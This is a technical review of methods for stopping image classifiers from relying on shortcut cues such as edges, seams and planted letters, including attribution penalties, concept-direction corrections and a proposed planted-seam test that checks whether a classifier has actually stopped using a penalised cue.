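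The table gives the best test accuracy from 30 random starts for networks that predict whether a sequence has a signal at its centre. The first three rows are named after the proteins involved. K562 is a leukaemia cell line, for which the network predicts how accessible the DNA is.

| Task | Without penalty (%) | With penalty (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SPI1 | 88.00 | 88.35 |
| GATA2 | 85.52 | 86.22 |
| Nanog, Oct4 and Sox2 | 84.64 | 85.44 |
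| K562 | 90.05 | 90.36 |

Accuracy rose slightly in all four tasks, so a smoothness penalty need not reduce accuracy when its scale suits the evidence. The penalty also seems to improve where the attribution falls. In a version that predicts the whole signal profile for Nanog, Oct4 and Sox2, the share of attribution on binding sites found by a separate experiment rose from 68.9 to 78.7 per cent. An automatic search of the attributions also found two known Nanog motifs that it had missed without the penalty.

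This worked because the unwanted attribution was narrower than the real motifs. A duck's outline and a hairline crack are equally narrow, so no cut-off can remove one and keep the other. A cut-off high enough to admit a one-pixel crack also admits everything else on the pixel grid, so the penalty has no effect. If the lesions are at least ten pixels across, however, the developer could suppress one-pixel outlines and speckle while leaving most of the lesion's attribution below the cut-off.

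### Rewarding sparse maps

A sparsity penalty rewards maps that put most of the attribution on a few pixels, rather than smooth maps. Erion and colleagues use the penalty $-2G$, where $G$ is the Gini index of sparsity, so training raises $G$.

The sparsity penalty was tested on medical records, not images. The records covered 13,000 people, and a network trained on only 100 of them had to predict from age, vital signs and laboratory results who would still be alive ten years later. Over 200 repetitions with different random samples, the penalty gave more accurate predictions and sparser models than the usual penalties on weights or gradients.

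In that experiment, $G$ was computed from each feature's average attribution over all patients. This makes sense for a feature such as age, which means the same thing for everybody. It makes little sense for a pixel, since cracks turn up in different places in different photographs, so an image version would have to compute $G$ separately for each map. For uniform attribution on $A$ of $N$ pixels, the index is

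$$G=1-\frac AN$$

In a 32 by 32 pixel image, this comes to 0.75 for the filled 16 by 16 square, 0.94 for its outline, 0.98 for the 1 by 16 line and 0.999 for a single pixel. The penalty now favours shapes like the crack. But it also favours the outline over the filled square, so it would encourage the bird classifier to concentrate on the edge of the duck.

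## Can edge features themselves be penalised?

A penalty on an attribution map can't separate the contrast at the duck's outline from the colour of the feathers there. Different units inside the network may respond to each, so a penalty on internal features could in principle weaken one and spare the other.

Deleting the edge filters in the first layer would remove any shortcut that depends on them, but later layers also need these filters to build shape and texture. Suppose one filter responds to lines that slope up to the right and another to lines that slope down. An upward line followed by a downward one makes a roof, the reverse order makes a valley, and many repetitions make the barring on a feather. The developer needs to stop the classifier from using one particular edge cue to predict the label, while leaving the filters in place for everything else.

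### Making single patches uninformative

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power*, attach a very small second classifier $h$ to an early layer $g$. At each position, the layer's output depends only on a small patch of the image, and $h$ tries to predict the image's label from that output alone. The rest of the network, $f$, predicts the label as usual. With $n$ positions, the network minimises

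$$\ell\big(f(g(x)),y\big)-\frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{i,j}\ell\big(h(g(x)_{ij}),y\big)$$

while $h$ minimises its own loss. The minus sign rewards the network when $h$ fails.

Suppose there are two classes, roofs and valleys, and every image has one upward and one downward line. The classifier $h$ uses the same weights at every position and has no information about where a patch is, so it can't do better than chance. Its loss is $\log 2=0.69$ per patch, and the penalty doesn't affect the arrangement of the lines. Now suppose that every roof image also has a third patch with a vertical line, an artefact of how the dataset was made, while that patch is blank in valley images. The third patch reveals the label, and the average loss of $h$ falls to 0.46. The network can bring it back to 0.69 only by making vertical lines and blank patches indistinguishable in the early layer. That removes the shortcut,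 but it also prevents the network from detecting vertical lines for any other purpose.

To test the method, Wang, Ge and colleagues collected about 50,000 black-and-white sketches of the 1,000 ImageNet categories. They took an AlexNet already trained on photographs and trained it for five more passes with the penalty. Its accuracy on the sketches rose from 12.04 to 13.06 per cent. It correctly classified 1,617 sketches that it had previously got wrong, but made new errors on 1,098. For example, it no longer mistook a stethoscope for a hook, but it now mistook keyboards with missing keys for crossword puzzles. The comparison seems to be with the original AlexNet, so the extra training alone might explain part of the small gain.

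The gain was larger on PACS, a smaller collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. When the network trained on the other three styles, its accuracy on sketches was 62.6 per cent with the penalty, compared with 54 per cent for an ordinary AlexNet. Accuracy rose to 64.1 per cent when $h$ used the second layer.

A sketch consists of little but edges, so the penalty can't have made these networks stop using edges. More likely, it made them rely less on colour and fine texture. The penalty also wouldn't distinguish a paste seam from the tip of a duck's bill, since either can reveal the label from a single patch. Wang, Ge and colleagues warn that the method can lower accuracy on ordinary images when local patterns really do indicate the category. A hairline crack is an extreme case, because one patch of it is enough to determine the label.

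*Mitigating Shortcut Learning* (2026) moves the adversary to a deep layer and gives it a different task. Each training image is clean, blurred, noisy or altered in colour. A small classifier learns to identify which from the deep features, while the network learns to make it fail. If no classifier could distinguish blurred images from clean ones, the deep features would no longer encode how sharp the edges are, although the early filters could still respond to edges. However, the small classifier may fail only because it is too weak, in which case the deep features still encode edge sharpness.

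### Independence from a deliberately limited model

A developer may find it easier to build a model that can use only the unwanted cue than to describe the cue itself. Bahng, Chun and colleagues (2019), in *Learning De-biased Representations with Biased Representations*, train such a limited model $g$ alongside the main one, $f$:

$$\min_f\Big\{\mathcal L(f)+\lambda\max_g\big(\mathrm{HSIC}(f,g)-\lambda_g\mathcal L(g)\big)\Big\}$$

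HSIC, the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion, measures the statistical dependence between the two models' features. The version they use is zero only if the features are independent. Both models are trained to classify well, but the limited model is also trained to stay predictable from $f$, while $f$ is trained to become independent of the limited model.

Their first test used handwritten digits on coloured backgrounds. The colour nearly always matched the digit in training but was random in the test. The limited model's filters covered a single pixel, so it could detect colour but not shape. Chakraborty and Das (2021) reran the original code in *RC2020 Report*. The table gives percentage accuracy on digits with random colours.

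| Training digits with matching colour (%) | No penalty, original | Penalty, original | No penalty, rerun | Penalty, rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9 | 10.4 | 22.7 | 10.2 | 21.1 |
| 99.7 | 33.4 | 64.2 | 48.6 | 62.0 |
| 99.5 | 72.1 | 76.0 | 73.0 | 75.8 |
| 99.0 | 89.1 | 88.1 | 88.1 | 87.6 |
| 95.0 | not tested | not tested | 96.9 | 96.5 |

Chakraborty and Das describe their results as within 1 per cent of the original, but in the second row the ordinary network did 15 points better in their rerun. This shrinks the penalty's gain from 31 points to 13. In both sets of results, the penalty gave no gain once 1 per cent of the digits broke the pattern. The ordinary network could then learn from those exceptions without the penalty.

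Bahng and colleagues also trained a ResNet-18 on nine broad ImageNet categories. The limited model was a BagNet restricted to patches of 43 pixels. Accuracy rose from 90.8 to 91.9 per cent on ordinary test photographs, and from 88.8 to 90.5 per cent on a measure that gives more weight to unusual pairings of texture and category. Chakraborty and Das couldn't reproduce this because training broke down after the first pass. They had to use batches of 16 images instead of 128, so their failure is weak evidence against the method.

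#### An edge-only model

For the bird classifier, the limited model could receive a Sobel edge map instead of the photograph. Nobody appears to have published this version, and it has two problems.

An edge map of a duck still shows the shape of its bill. Bahng and colleagues say that the limited model should ideally capture only the unwanted cue, but a model given the whole edge map can also capture the bill's shape. Restricting the model to small windows would help, because it could then detect lettering, seams and feather barring, but not how the outline fits together.

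Second, independence conflicts with accuracy when edges predict the label well. If two classifiers are each right 90 per cent of the time, they must agree on at least 80 per cent of images. With two equally common classes, independent answers would agree on only about half of them. A strong penalty would therefore push the main classifier towards wrong answers. The developer could instead require independence within each class, so that among waterbirds, for example, the edge model's score doesn't help predict the main classifier's score. Bahng and colleagues note that fairness researchers have used this weaker condition.

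How the limited model is trained also matters. *Diffusing DeBias* (2025) looks at related methods that use a biased model to reweight the training images. It points out that the few images where a shortcut fails act as noise when the biased model is learning that shortcut, so it trains the model on synthetic images in which the shortcut holds much more consistently.

### Cues that re-emerge in deeper layers

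When the developer knows where the unwanted edges are, a penalty can act on the network's activations at those places. Zhang, Williams and Toni (2023), in *Targeted Activation Penalties Help CNNs Ignore Spurious Signals*, argue that this is sometimes necessary, because a cue that a gradient penalty has suppressed at the input can re-emerge in deeper layers. Their own penalty is

$$\frac1L\sum_{l=1}^{L}\big\|D_l(M)\odot A^l\big\|_1$$

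Here $A^l$ is the sum of all channels' activations at layer $l$, and $D_l(M)$ is the mask of unwanted pixels, slightly widened and then shrunk to the layer's grid. The penalty contains no derivative, so it slows training very little. A VGG-16 ran 11.8 training steps per second with it, 12.1 without any penalty, and 2.6 with a masked gradient penalty.

In one experiment, they added letters to the corners of knee X-rays. The letters indicated the grade of osteoarthritis on a five-step scale, for example "ABC" for grade 0. In the second test, they assigned the letters at random. The table shows the average error, in grades, for VGG-16. The last two columns give the share of the letters' area that fell among the strongest quarter of input gradients and of activations in the last penalised layer.

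| Training | Error, matching letters | Error, random letters | Letters in strong gradients (%) | Letters in strong activations (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-rays without letters | 0.490 | 0.490 | 1 | 2 |
| Letters, no penalty | 0.000 | 1.587 | 66 | 100 |
| Letters, masked gradient penalty | 0.275 | 1.167 | 2 | 100 |
| Letters, activation penalty | 0.399 | 0.587 | 7 | 6 |

The third row is the evidence for re-emergence. The letters nearly vanished from the input gradient, yet they dominated the last layer and the network still depended on them. The activation penalty removed most of this dependence.

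"Re-emerge" may be misleading, since the letters were probably never absent from the layers in between. Even in the network trained without letters, they fell almost entirely within the strongest quarter of activations in the first three of the four layers measured. Letters have sharp edges, which convolutional filters respond to. The share of the letters within that quarter dropped to 2 per cent only in the last layer, so strong activations in early layers aren't evidence that a network relies on the letters.

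Gradient penalties didn't always fail, either. On chest X-rays with similar letters, VGG-16 with a masked gradient penalty had an F1 score of 0.936 with matching letters and 0.928 after the letters were swapped. A DenseNet-121's score fell from 0.994 to 0.429, but its chosen penalty strength was only $10^{-7}$, and its scores were almost identical to those of the unpenalised network. The penalty probably had no effect there, so the result is poor evidence for re-emergence.

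An activation penalty suits letters in the corner of an image, where the classifier needs no other features. Along a duck's outline, it would suppress every unit that responds there, including those that detect the bill. The penalty is also less precise in deeper layers, where the grid is so coarse that nearly every cell contains some edge. Zhang and colleagues tested imprecise masks, which they generated from the gradients of a network trained on a few clean images. On the knee X-rays, two of the three architectures relied more on the letters when the masks covered a larger area.

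A more recent method works on hidden layers without a mask. *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* (2025) uses the intermediate layers of specialist teacher networks to guide a network's training. On chest X-rays and skin lesions with shortcuts spread equally across the classes, it reports that the resulting network matches or beats one trained on clean images. This comparison slightly favours the method, because the added marks may mislead a network that has never seen them, as watermarks misled the networks trained without them in the experiment by Clark and colleagues.

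### Penalising a direction in a hidden layer

Some cues don't stay in one place, and a network may represent them as a direction in a hidden layer. Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues (2023), in *From Hope to Safety*, split a trained network into a lower part, which turns the image into activations $a(x)$, and an upper part $\tilde f$, which turns those activations into a score. If $h$ is the direction in which the activations move when the cue appears, the penalty is

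$$\big(\nabla_a\tilde f(a(x))\cdot h\big)^2$$

The penalty is zero when a small move along the direction $h$ leaves the score unchanged. Dreyer and colleagues freeze the lower part of the network so that $h$ keeps its meaning. This also leaves the edge filters unchanged, so training changes only how the upper part uses them.

They tested the penalty on four shortcuts, two of which covered the whole image. The table gives accuracy in per cent for VGG-16.

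| Shortcut | Clean images, before | Clean images, after | With shortcut, before | With shortcut, after | With shortcut, masked gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brighter hand X-rays | 78.8 | 78.8 | 49.8 | 77.7 | 49.8 |
| Message hidden in pixel values of skin images | 76.2 | 74.3 | 34.9 | 57.0 | 42.8 |
| Timestamp on ImageNet photographs | 68.7 | 68.5 | 43.5 | 62.6 | 49.6 |
| Collars in a hair-colour task | 93.7 | 93.6 | 82.8 | 92.6 | 91.2 |

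When a cue covers the whole image, so does its pixel mask, so the masked penalty unsurprisingly did little for the first two. Accuracy on clean images sometimes fell further with other architectures. An EfficientNet, for example, fell from 96.6 to 92.0 per cent on hair colour. Deleting the direction altogether was riskier, and cut the EfficientNet's clean accuracy on skin images from 84.2 to 19.7 per cent.

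The penalty can also apply to a single class. The timestamp was a shortcut for "tench", but related features help to recognise a digital clock. When Dreyer and colleagues penalised only the tench score, accuracy on clocks and similar classes was preserved, whereas methods that changed the activations for every class reduced it. This is the clearest published example of stopping a classifier from using a feature for one class while keeping that feature available for others.

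#### Defining an edge concept

Dreyer and colleagues didn't test an edge concept. Their best method of finding a direction uses images with the cue ($t=1$) and without it ($t=0$):

$$h=\sum_x\big(a(x)-\bar a\big)\big(t-\bar t\big)$$

This direction points from the average activation without the cue to the average with it. In VGG-16, its similarity to the true average change was above 90 per cent, compared with less than 60 per cent for directions from ordinary linear classifiers. *Probing the Probes* (2025) likewise finds that such classifiers can recognise a concept accurately while relying heavily on features that merely accompany it.

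Comparing sharp photographs with blurred copies would give a direction for "sharp edges", but that direction would include the edges of the bill, the reeds and the feather barring. Comparing pasted birds that have hard borders with ones that have blended borders would give a narrower direction for "seam". If only waterbirds had seams, this direction would mix "seam" with "waterbird". *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) describes this problem for confounders in general.

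For example, suppose the score is 3 times a seam unit plus 2 times a bill unit. With the correct direction $(1,0)$, the smallest weight change that removes the penalty sets the seam weight to 0 and keeps the bill weight at 2. With a mixed direction $(0.8,0.6)$, the smallest change sets the weights to 0.12 and −0.16, so the network also loses the bill as evidence. *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025) tries to separate the directions of correlated concepts after training. The dependence on labelled examples remains, though, and *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) still lists it among the assumptions of standard corrections.

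#### Comparing two versions of the same image

*Invariance Pair Guidance* (2025) comes closer to addressing how an unwanted cue affects the class score. It multiplies each feature by its last-layer weight to get the feature's contribution to the score, then compares these contributions for two images that differ only in that cue.

Suppose a classifier is given two pictures of a duck, one on water and one on a lawn. Its waterbird score uses a bill feature with a weight of 1.5 and a contrast feature with a weight of 1. On water, the bill feature is 2 and the contrast feature is 3, so each contributes 3 to the score. On the lawn, the bill still contributes 3, but the contrast feature drops to 0 and contributes nothing. Since the whole difference comes from the contrast feature, correcting for it would reduce that feature's weight and leave the bill's weight and the edge filters unchanged. In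 a real network, the features are rarely so neatly separated, and the developer still has to obtain the second picture.

### Editing the photographs instead

A developer who can edit photographs could also leave the loss alone and change the training set. Blurring every image looks like the direct way to discourage reliance on edges, but it may weaken the wrong ones. Averaging each pixel with its two neighbours has these effects:

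| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Step between feathers and water | 10, 10, 10, 50, 50, 50 | 10, 10, 23, 37, 50, 50 |
| Crack | 10, 10, 10, 50, 10, 10, 10 | 10, 10, 23, 23, 23, 10, 10 |

After blurring, any detector a few pixels wide still measures the full contrast of 40 at the step, while the crack has lost two thirds of its contrast. The network would also receive sharp photographs once deployed, unless the developer blurred those too.

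Randomising a cue targets the shortcut more precisely, because it breaks the cue's link with the label without removing the cue. *Robust and Generalizable Visual Representation Learning via Random Convolutions* (2020) passes training images through filters with random weights, which alters colours and fine edges but largely preserves larger shapes. On the ImageNet sketches, this raised an AlexNet's accuracy from 10.28 to 18.09 per cent, compared with 17.62 per cent for a network trained on stylised images. Both results are well above the patch penalty's 13.06 per cent, although the patch penalty started from a stronger network. *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (2026) cites earlier work by Hermann and colleagues for the view that data and augmentation can affect texture bias as much as architecture does.

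Editing the training images doesn't always work better than a penalty. In the nine-category test by Bahng and colleagues, stylised training scored 61.1 per cent on corrupted photographs, against 57.5 for their penalty. But on the measure for unusual textures it scored only 86.6 per cent, below both the penalty (90.5) and ordinary training (88.8).

In the duck example, random filters or new textures wouldn't break the link between waterbirds and water, because the bird would still be on the lake. The developer would have to change the backgrounds without leaving seams that reveal the label. Finding a concept direction also requires edited pictures, but only enough to estimate an average, while retraining requires enough to change which features predict the label across the whole training set.

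## Does less attribution on edges mean less reliance on edges?

Suppose the developer trains the bird classifier with an edge-weighted penalty, and the duck's outline fades from the attribution map. The classifier may have stopped using the outline, or it may still be using it as much as before, through slightly different pixels.

### Two pixels that always agree

Let a classifier's score depend on two neighbouring pixels, with a number $c$ between 0 and 1 that sets how much each one counts:

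$$f_c(x)=(1-c)\,x_1+c\,x_2$$

If the two pixels are equal in every image, the score is the same for every $c$, so we cannot distinguish the versions by their scores on such images. But the input gradient is $(1-c,\;c)$. If an edge detector marks only the first pixel, the squared penalty is $(1-c)^2$, and training can reduce it from 1 to 0 by raising $c$. Even a very weak penalty can cause this change, because the classification loss is the same for every $c$.

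The same thing can happen at an edge, such as the step in the earlier row 10, 10, 10, 50, 50, 50, where the Sobel filter marked only the two middle pixels. Consider the score

$$(1-c)(x_4-x_3)+c\,(x_5-x_2)$$

The score equals 40 for every $c$. At $c=0$ all the attribution is on the marked pixels, and at $c=1$ none of it is, because the network detects the edge from the pixels on either side of them. Setting the whole row to 30 drops the score to 0 in both cases, so the network's reliance on the edge hasn't changed. In photographs, neighbouring pixels are only nearly equal, so moving the detector outwards may reduce accuracy a little, but probably much less than giving up the edge would.

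Now let $x_1$ and $x_2$ stand for two different cues, the duck's contrast with the water and the colour of its plumage. Both equal 1 for every waterbird in the training photographs, so the score is again the same for every $c$. On a lawn, the contrast cue drops to 0 while the plumage cue stays at 1, and the score becomes $c$. A penalty that moves attribution from $x_1$ to $x_2$ therefore changes the score there. The formula is identical in both examples, so we can't tell from the attribution map which one applies. That depends on whether the two inputs can differ in the images people will use the classifier on. The contrast and the plumage can, but an edge and its flanks hardly ever do.

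### Networks with altered maps

Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020) prove a general version of the two-pixel argument in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*. Suppose every image satisfies a linear relation $n\cdot x=b$. Adding $\lambda(n\cdot x-b)$ to a linear score $w\cdot x$ then leaves every image's score unchanged but changes the gradient from $w$ to $w+\lambda n$. Setting $w=(1,0)$, $n=(1,-1)$, $b=0$ and $\lambda=-c$ gives the gradient $(1-c,\;c)$ again.

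Their theorem also covers deep networks and curved relations. If the images vary in only $d$ directions out of $D$, then for any target gradient map there is another classifier that gives the same outputs on all the images and has a gradient map close to the target. After suitable scaling, the mean squared difference from the target is at most $d/D$. The theorem shows only that such a classifier exists, not that ordinary training would find it.

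In their example from banking, a loan model gives gender a weight of 0.9 and income a weight of 0.1. The bank then adds a third input, taxes, which always equal 0.4 times income. It also adds $1000\times(0.4\times\text{income}-\text{taxes})$, which is always zero, to the score. The weights are now 0.9 for gender, 400.1 for income and −1000 for taxes. Gender looks negligible beside the other two, but every decision stays the same. Large attributions that cancel out could lower the *share* of attribution on edges in the same way.

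In the image experiments, Anders and colleagues trained copies of classifiers so that their attribution maps showed the number 42. Accuracy changed by about 0.2 per cent.

Heo, Joo and Moon (2019) studied a case closer to the developer's in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*. They continued training networks already trained on ImageNet, adding a penalty on the attribution map. One version penalised attribution on the pixels that the original network's map had ranked highest, much as an edge-weighted penalty penalises attribution on edge pixels. With Grad-CAM as the attribution method, a ResNet-50's accuracy fell only from 76.1 to 74.7 per cent.

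Researchers tested whether a DenseNet-121 retrained with an attribution penalty relied on different pixels or only produced a different attribution map. They altered images step by step, starting with the pixels ranked most important. When they followed the original network's map, the predictions of the original and retrained networks deteriorated almost identically. The retrained network's own map was a worse guide to which pixels mattered than a random order. The retrained network was apparently still using the penalised pixels, even though they had disappeared from its map.

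This is the most direct evidence against taking a darker map at face value, but Heo and colleagues set out to make the map misleading, and they report this check for only one combination of network and method. They also started from networks that had already learned which pixels to use. A developer who trains from scratch, with another good cue available, might do better. But the problem can also arise unintentionally. When Zhang and colleagues used a masked gradient penalty on knee X-rays, the planted letters vanished from the input gradient but not from the deeper layers.

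An attribution map can also change while the network stays the same. In *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019) made barely visible changes to photographs, so that a picture of a dog could produce the attribution map of a cat. The predicted class never changed in their tests on VGG-16. They trace the effect to the curvature of the surface of images with equal output. The gradient is perpendicular to this surface, so where the surface bends sharply, a small step along it changes the gradient's direction a lot. Computing the map with smoothed activation functions made it harder to manipulate. A penalty that achieves low attribution on one training photograph therefore doesn't guarantee low attribution on an almost identical one, a problem that Ghitu and colleagues tried to solve with their robust penalty.

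Anders and colleagues propose a different repair that keeps only the part of the gradient along directions in which real images vary. In the two-pixel example the only such direction is $(1,1)$, so every gradient $(1-c,\;c)$ becomes $(0.5,\;0.5)$. A penalty on this corrected map would be the same for every $c$, so the network couldn't lower it by reading the neighbouring pixel. However, nobody knows those directions exactly for photographs. Estimating them for the small images of CIFAR-10 took about 48 hours on four graphics processors, and Anders and colleagues used the correction to view maps, not to train networks.

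### Better maps and better diagnoses

A developer cares more about whether the network works on new data than whether it still uses the penalised pixels. In *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) tested whether networks with better attribution maps also generalise better.

They built three tasks with a shortcut that reversed between training and testing. In the artificial one, the network had to tell images with one cross from images with two. A small box in a bottom corner gave the answer away in training, but its position had the opposite meaning in the test. The other two tasks used chest X-rays:

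- **Enlarged hearts:** 90 per cent of the sick patients in the training set came from one image collection (PadChest) and 10 per cent from another (NIH). In the test set the proportions were reversed. The mask of relevant pixels was a circle that left out the borders of the image.
- **Pneumonia:** 90 per cent of the sick patients in the training set had their X-ray taken from one side of the body, front or back, and in the test set most came from the other. The masks were boxes that experts had drawn around the signs of disease.

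The researchers trained a ResNet-18 in six ways, with ten random starts each. Besides ordinary training, they used the masked gradient penalty of Ross and colleagues, and GradMask, which penalises the gradient outside the mask of the difference between the two class scores. "Masked" training shuffled the pixels outside the mask. In ActDiff, the network received each image with and without this shuffling, and training penalised differences between its internal features. The adversarial version trained a second network to detect the shuffling from those features, while the classifier learned to prevent that detection.

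They then measured how much the strongest input gradients overlapped with the mask, in the same way as Saporta and colleagues. The table shows the results when the shortcut was reversed in the test.

| Training | Heart, AUROC | Heart, overlap | Pneumonia, AUROC | Pneumonia, overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 0.59 | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| Masked | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.05 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.15 |
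| Adversarial | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.11 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.49 | 0.22 |
| Masked gradient penalty | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.21 | 0.13 |

On pneumonia, ActDiff had the best AUROC with hardly more overlap than ordinary training, while GradMask had the most overlap but did no better than chance. On enlarged hearts, masked training gave the best AUROC without changing the overlap, although ActDiff and GradMask improved both measures. Across all the random starts, Viviano and colleagues found that networks with more overlap generalised better on the artificial images but found no such relationship on the X-rays.

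The artificial task also has an exception. The masked network ignored the box because the box's position had been scrambled throughout training, but its attribution maps didn't move away from the box as those of the four penalised networks did. One would expect this from the argument by Anders and colleagues, because training had given the network no reason to have any particular gradient at the box.

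On the pneumonia X-rays, the masked gradient penalty scored almost exactly the same as ordinary training, so it probably had little effect there, and the result can't show what a working penalty would do. GradMask scored 0.49, compared with 0.20 for ordinary training, which fell far below chance because the reversed shortcut misled it. GradMask may have removed the shortcut and learned nothing useful, or it may have learned real signs of pneumonia that the remaining shortcut cancelled out. A test without the shortcut could have distinguished between these explanations.

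The overlap for hearts is also hard to interpret. A circle that just touches the sides of a square image covers 79 per cent of it, and with a mask that large even a random map would have an overlap of about 0.65. Finally, the researchers chose each method's settings on validation images with the same reversal as the test images. A developer without such images might choose worse settings.

### Where penalties have helped

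When X-rays came from evenly mixed sources, the penalties brought little or no benefit. Ordinary training scored 0.93 on hearts and 0.76 on pneumonia, GradMask came within 0.01 of both scores, and ActDiff lowered them to 0.80 and 0.60. The penalties did better under a shift, and there are clearer successes with other kinds of images. Ross and colleagues' penalty removed the harm that decoy squares caused on handwritten digits, and Rao and colleagues' energy loss made their networks better at recognising waterbirds on land.

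These successes seem to differ from the X-ray case in where the cue was. A decoy square sits in a corner, away from the digit, and the lake is mostly outside the box around the bird. Once the network stops using those pixels, the remaining ones don't carry the same information. But the side from which an X-ray is taken changes the whole image, including the lungs. A network could therefore attribute everything to the lungs, as the mask requires, and still use them to recognise that side. Viviano and colleagues likewise conclude that the cause of poor generalisation may not always be confined to a region.

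By this reasoning, a penalty is most likely to work for edges well away from the object, such as the lettering of a watermark. The contrast between the duck and the lake is more like the X-ray case, because the penalised outline has feathers on one side and water on the other, and the network can still compare them a few pixels away from the outline.

### A test for one classifier

A developer can determine whether less attribution on edges means less reliance on them in a particular classifier by planting an edge cue and then changing it. Wall inspection is a good setting for this test because the real evidence can be as thin as the planted edge.

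1. Collect equal numbers of photographs of cracked and intact concrete, and record the width of each crack.
2. Add a faint seam to 90 per cent of the cracked walls and 10 per cent of the intact ones in the training set. The seam is a sharp step in brightness, lighter on one side and darker on the other, that fades back into the wall over about ten pixels. It should be in a different place each time and never touch a crack.
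3. Train one group of networks normally and one with the edge-weighted penalty. Train a third with the same penalty but with edge maps taken from other photographs, to see what a penalty does when it isn't aimed at the right edges. Train a fourth normally, with seams on half of each class. Use about ten random starts per group.
4. Test them all on the same new photographs in four versions: with seams as in training, without seams, with the proportions reversed, and with reversed seams that have been blurred.

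The seams fade so that no broad area is lighter or darker than the rest. Otherwise a network could use the area's brightness instead of the edge, which would be the same shortcut in another form. Because the developer still has the original photographs, removing a seam leaves no grey patch that could disrupt the network's predictions for other reasons.

Two hypothetical networks show how to read the accuracies, which are in per cent. One uses only the seam, and the other ignores the seam and classifies 85 per cent of walls correctly from their cracks.

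| Network | Seams as in training | No seams | Seams reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses only the seam | 90 | 50 | 10 |
| Uses only the cracks | 85 | 85 | 85 |

The worse network looks better in the first column, so the developer should judge the penalty by the other two columns. The developer should also choose the penalty's strength using a separate set of photographs.

The blurred seams test whether a network reads edges from their flanks. As in the earlier example of a blurred step, averaging neighbouring pixels weakens the contrast at the centre but leaves it intact for a detector a few pixels wide. Blurring a reversed seam should therefore make it less misleading to a narrow detector, but do little for one that has moved outwards. For the same reason, robustness to blur alone is a misleading sign that a network has stopped using edges.

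It is worth computing a second attribution map with a method that the penalty did not use. When Heo and colleagues penalised the top-ranked pixels of Grad-CAM maps on a ResNet-50, they counted 99.9 per cent of the Grad-CAM maps as successfully altered but only 5.3 per cent of the LRP maps. This check is unreliable, though, because a penalty on one method's maps can also alter another's. On a VGG-19, a penalty that shifted the centre of the Grad-CAM map succeeded for 81.0 per cent of the Grad-CAM maps and 66.3 per cent of the LRP maps.

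The developer needs to measure recall on thin cracks, the share of them that the network finds, separately on photographs without seams. Suppose the developer widens the penalised band by one pixel on each side to stop a network reading the step from its flanks. The network can still measure the step from the first and sixth pixels. It cannot detect a one-pixel crack in the same way, because the band now covers the crack completely and everything beyond is plain wall. The penalty could thus suppress the real evidence and leave the shortcut in use. With 200 hairline cracks and a recall of 80 per cent, the standard error is about 3 points, so the test needs at least 200 cracks to detect a moderate loss.

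| Result, compared with no penalty | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| The seam is darker on the map, but accuracy with reversed seams hasn't improved | The attribution moved and the reliance stayed |
| Accuracy with reversed seams rises to the level without seams, and that level hasn't dropped | The network has stopped relying on the seam |
| Accuracy with reversed seams rises, but accuracy without seams falls | The penalty weakened useful evidence too |
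| Reversed seams now do as much harm blurred as sharp | The network reads the seam from further away |
| The second map is still bright on the seam, and reversed seams still do harm | The penalty mainly changed the map it was computed from |
| The second map is still bright on the seam, but reversed seams do no harm | That map isn't evidence of a shortcut |
| Recall falls for hairline cracks but not for wide ones | The penalty is too costly for this task, even if it removed the seam |

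If the penalty works equally well with the wrong edge maps, its benefit comes from shrinking gradients overall rather than from targeting edges. The group with balanced seams shows how well a network can do when the seam was never useful. It also shows whether the network's attribution maps highlight the seam anyway, as the balanced networks' maps highlighted the watermark in the study by Clark and colleagues.

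A good result for the seam wouldn't necessarily carry over to the duck's outline, which is longer, always in the same position relative to the bird, and hard to separate from the bird's shape. To test the outline, the developer would still need pictures of the same birds on different backgrounds.

### Auditing a whole dataset

The planted-cue test requires the developer to know which cue to plant. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) offers an audit for cues that people can't see, such as the features that reveal a patient's sex on an X-ray. The method, OSCAR, compares three networks: the one under audit, a reference network trained on balanced data, and one trained to predict the suspected attribute instead of the label.

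For each network, it divides the attribution maps into regions, ranks the regions in every image by their average attribution, and takes the median rank of each region over the dataset. It then asks whether the audited network ranks regions like the attribute network, beyond what both share with the reference. With $r_{TA}$ for the correlation between the audited network and the attribute network, and $r_{TB}$ and $r_{AB}$ for their correlations with the balanced one, this partial correlation is

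$$\frac{r_{TA}-r_{TB}\,r_{AB}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{TB}^2)(1-r_{AB}^2)}}$$

If $r_{TA}$ is 0.8 and the other two are 0.6, the result is $0.44/0.64=0.69$. If $r_{TA}$ is 0.36 instead, the result is zero because the reference explains all of the similarity.

The experiments used portraits of celebrities (hair colour, with gender as the shortcut), chest X-rays (fluid around the lungs, with sex as the shortcut) and brain scans. With heavily skewed training data, the partial correlation for a ResNet-50 was 0.96 to 0.97 on the portraits, 0.90 to 0.92 on the X-rays and 0.89 on the scans. As Achara and colleagues balanced the training data step by step, the partial correlation fell and accuracy for the worst-served group rose. Most attribution studies do not show such a link to behaviour. By contrast, a simple classifier could predict gender from the ResNet-50's internal features about equally well after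 skewed and balanced training (an AUROC of 0.982 against 0.972), so finding a feature inside a network is a poor sign that the network relies on it.

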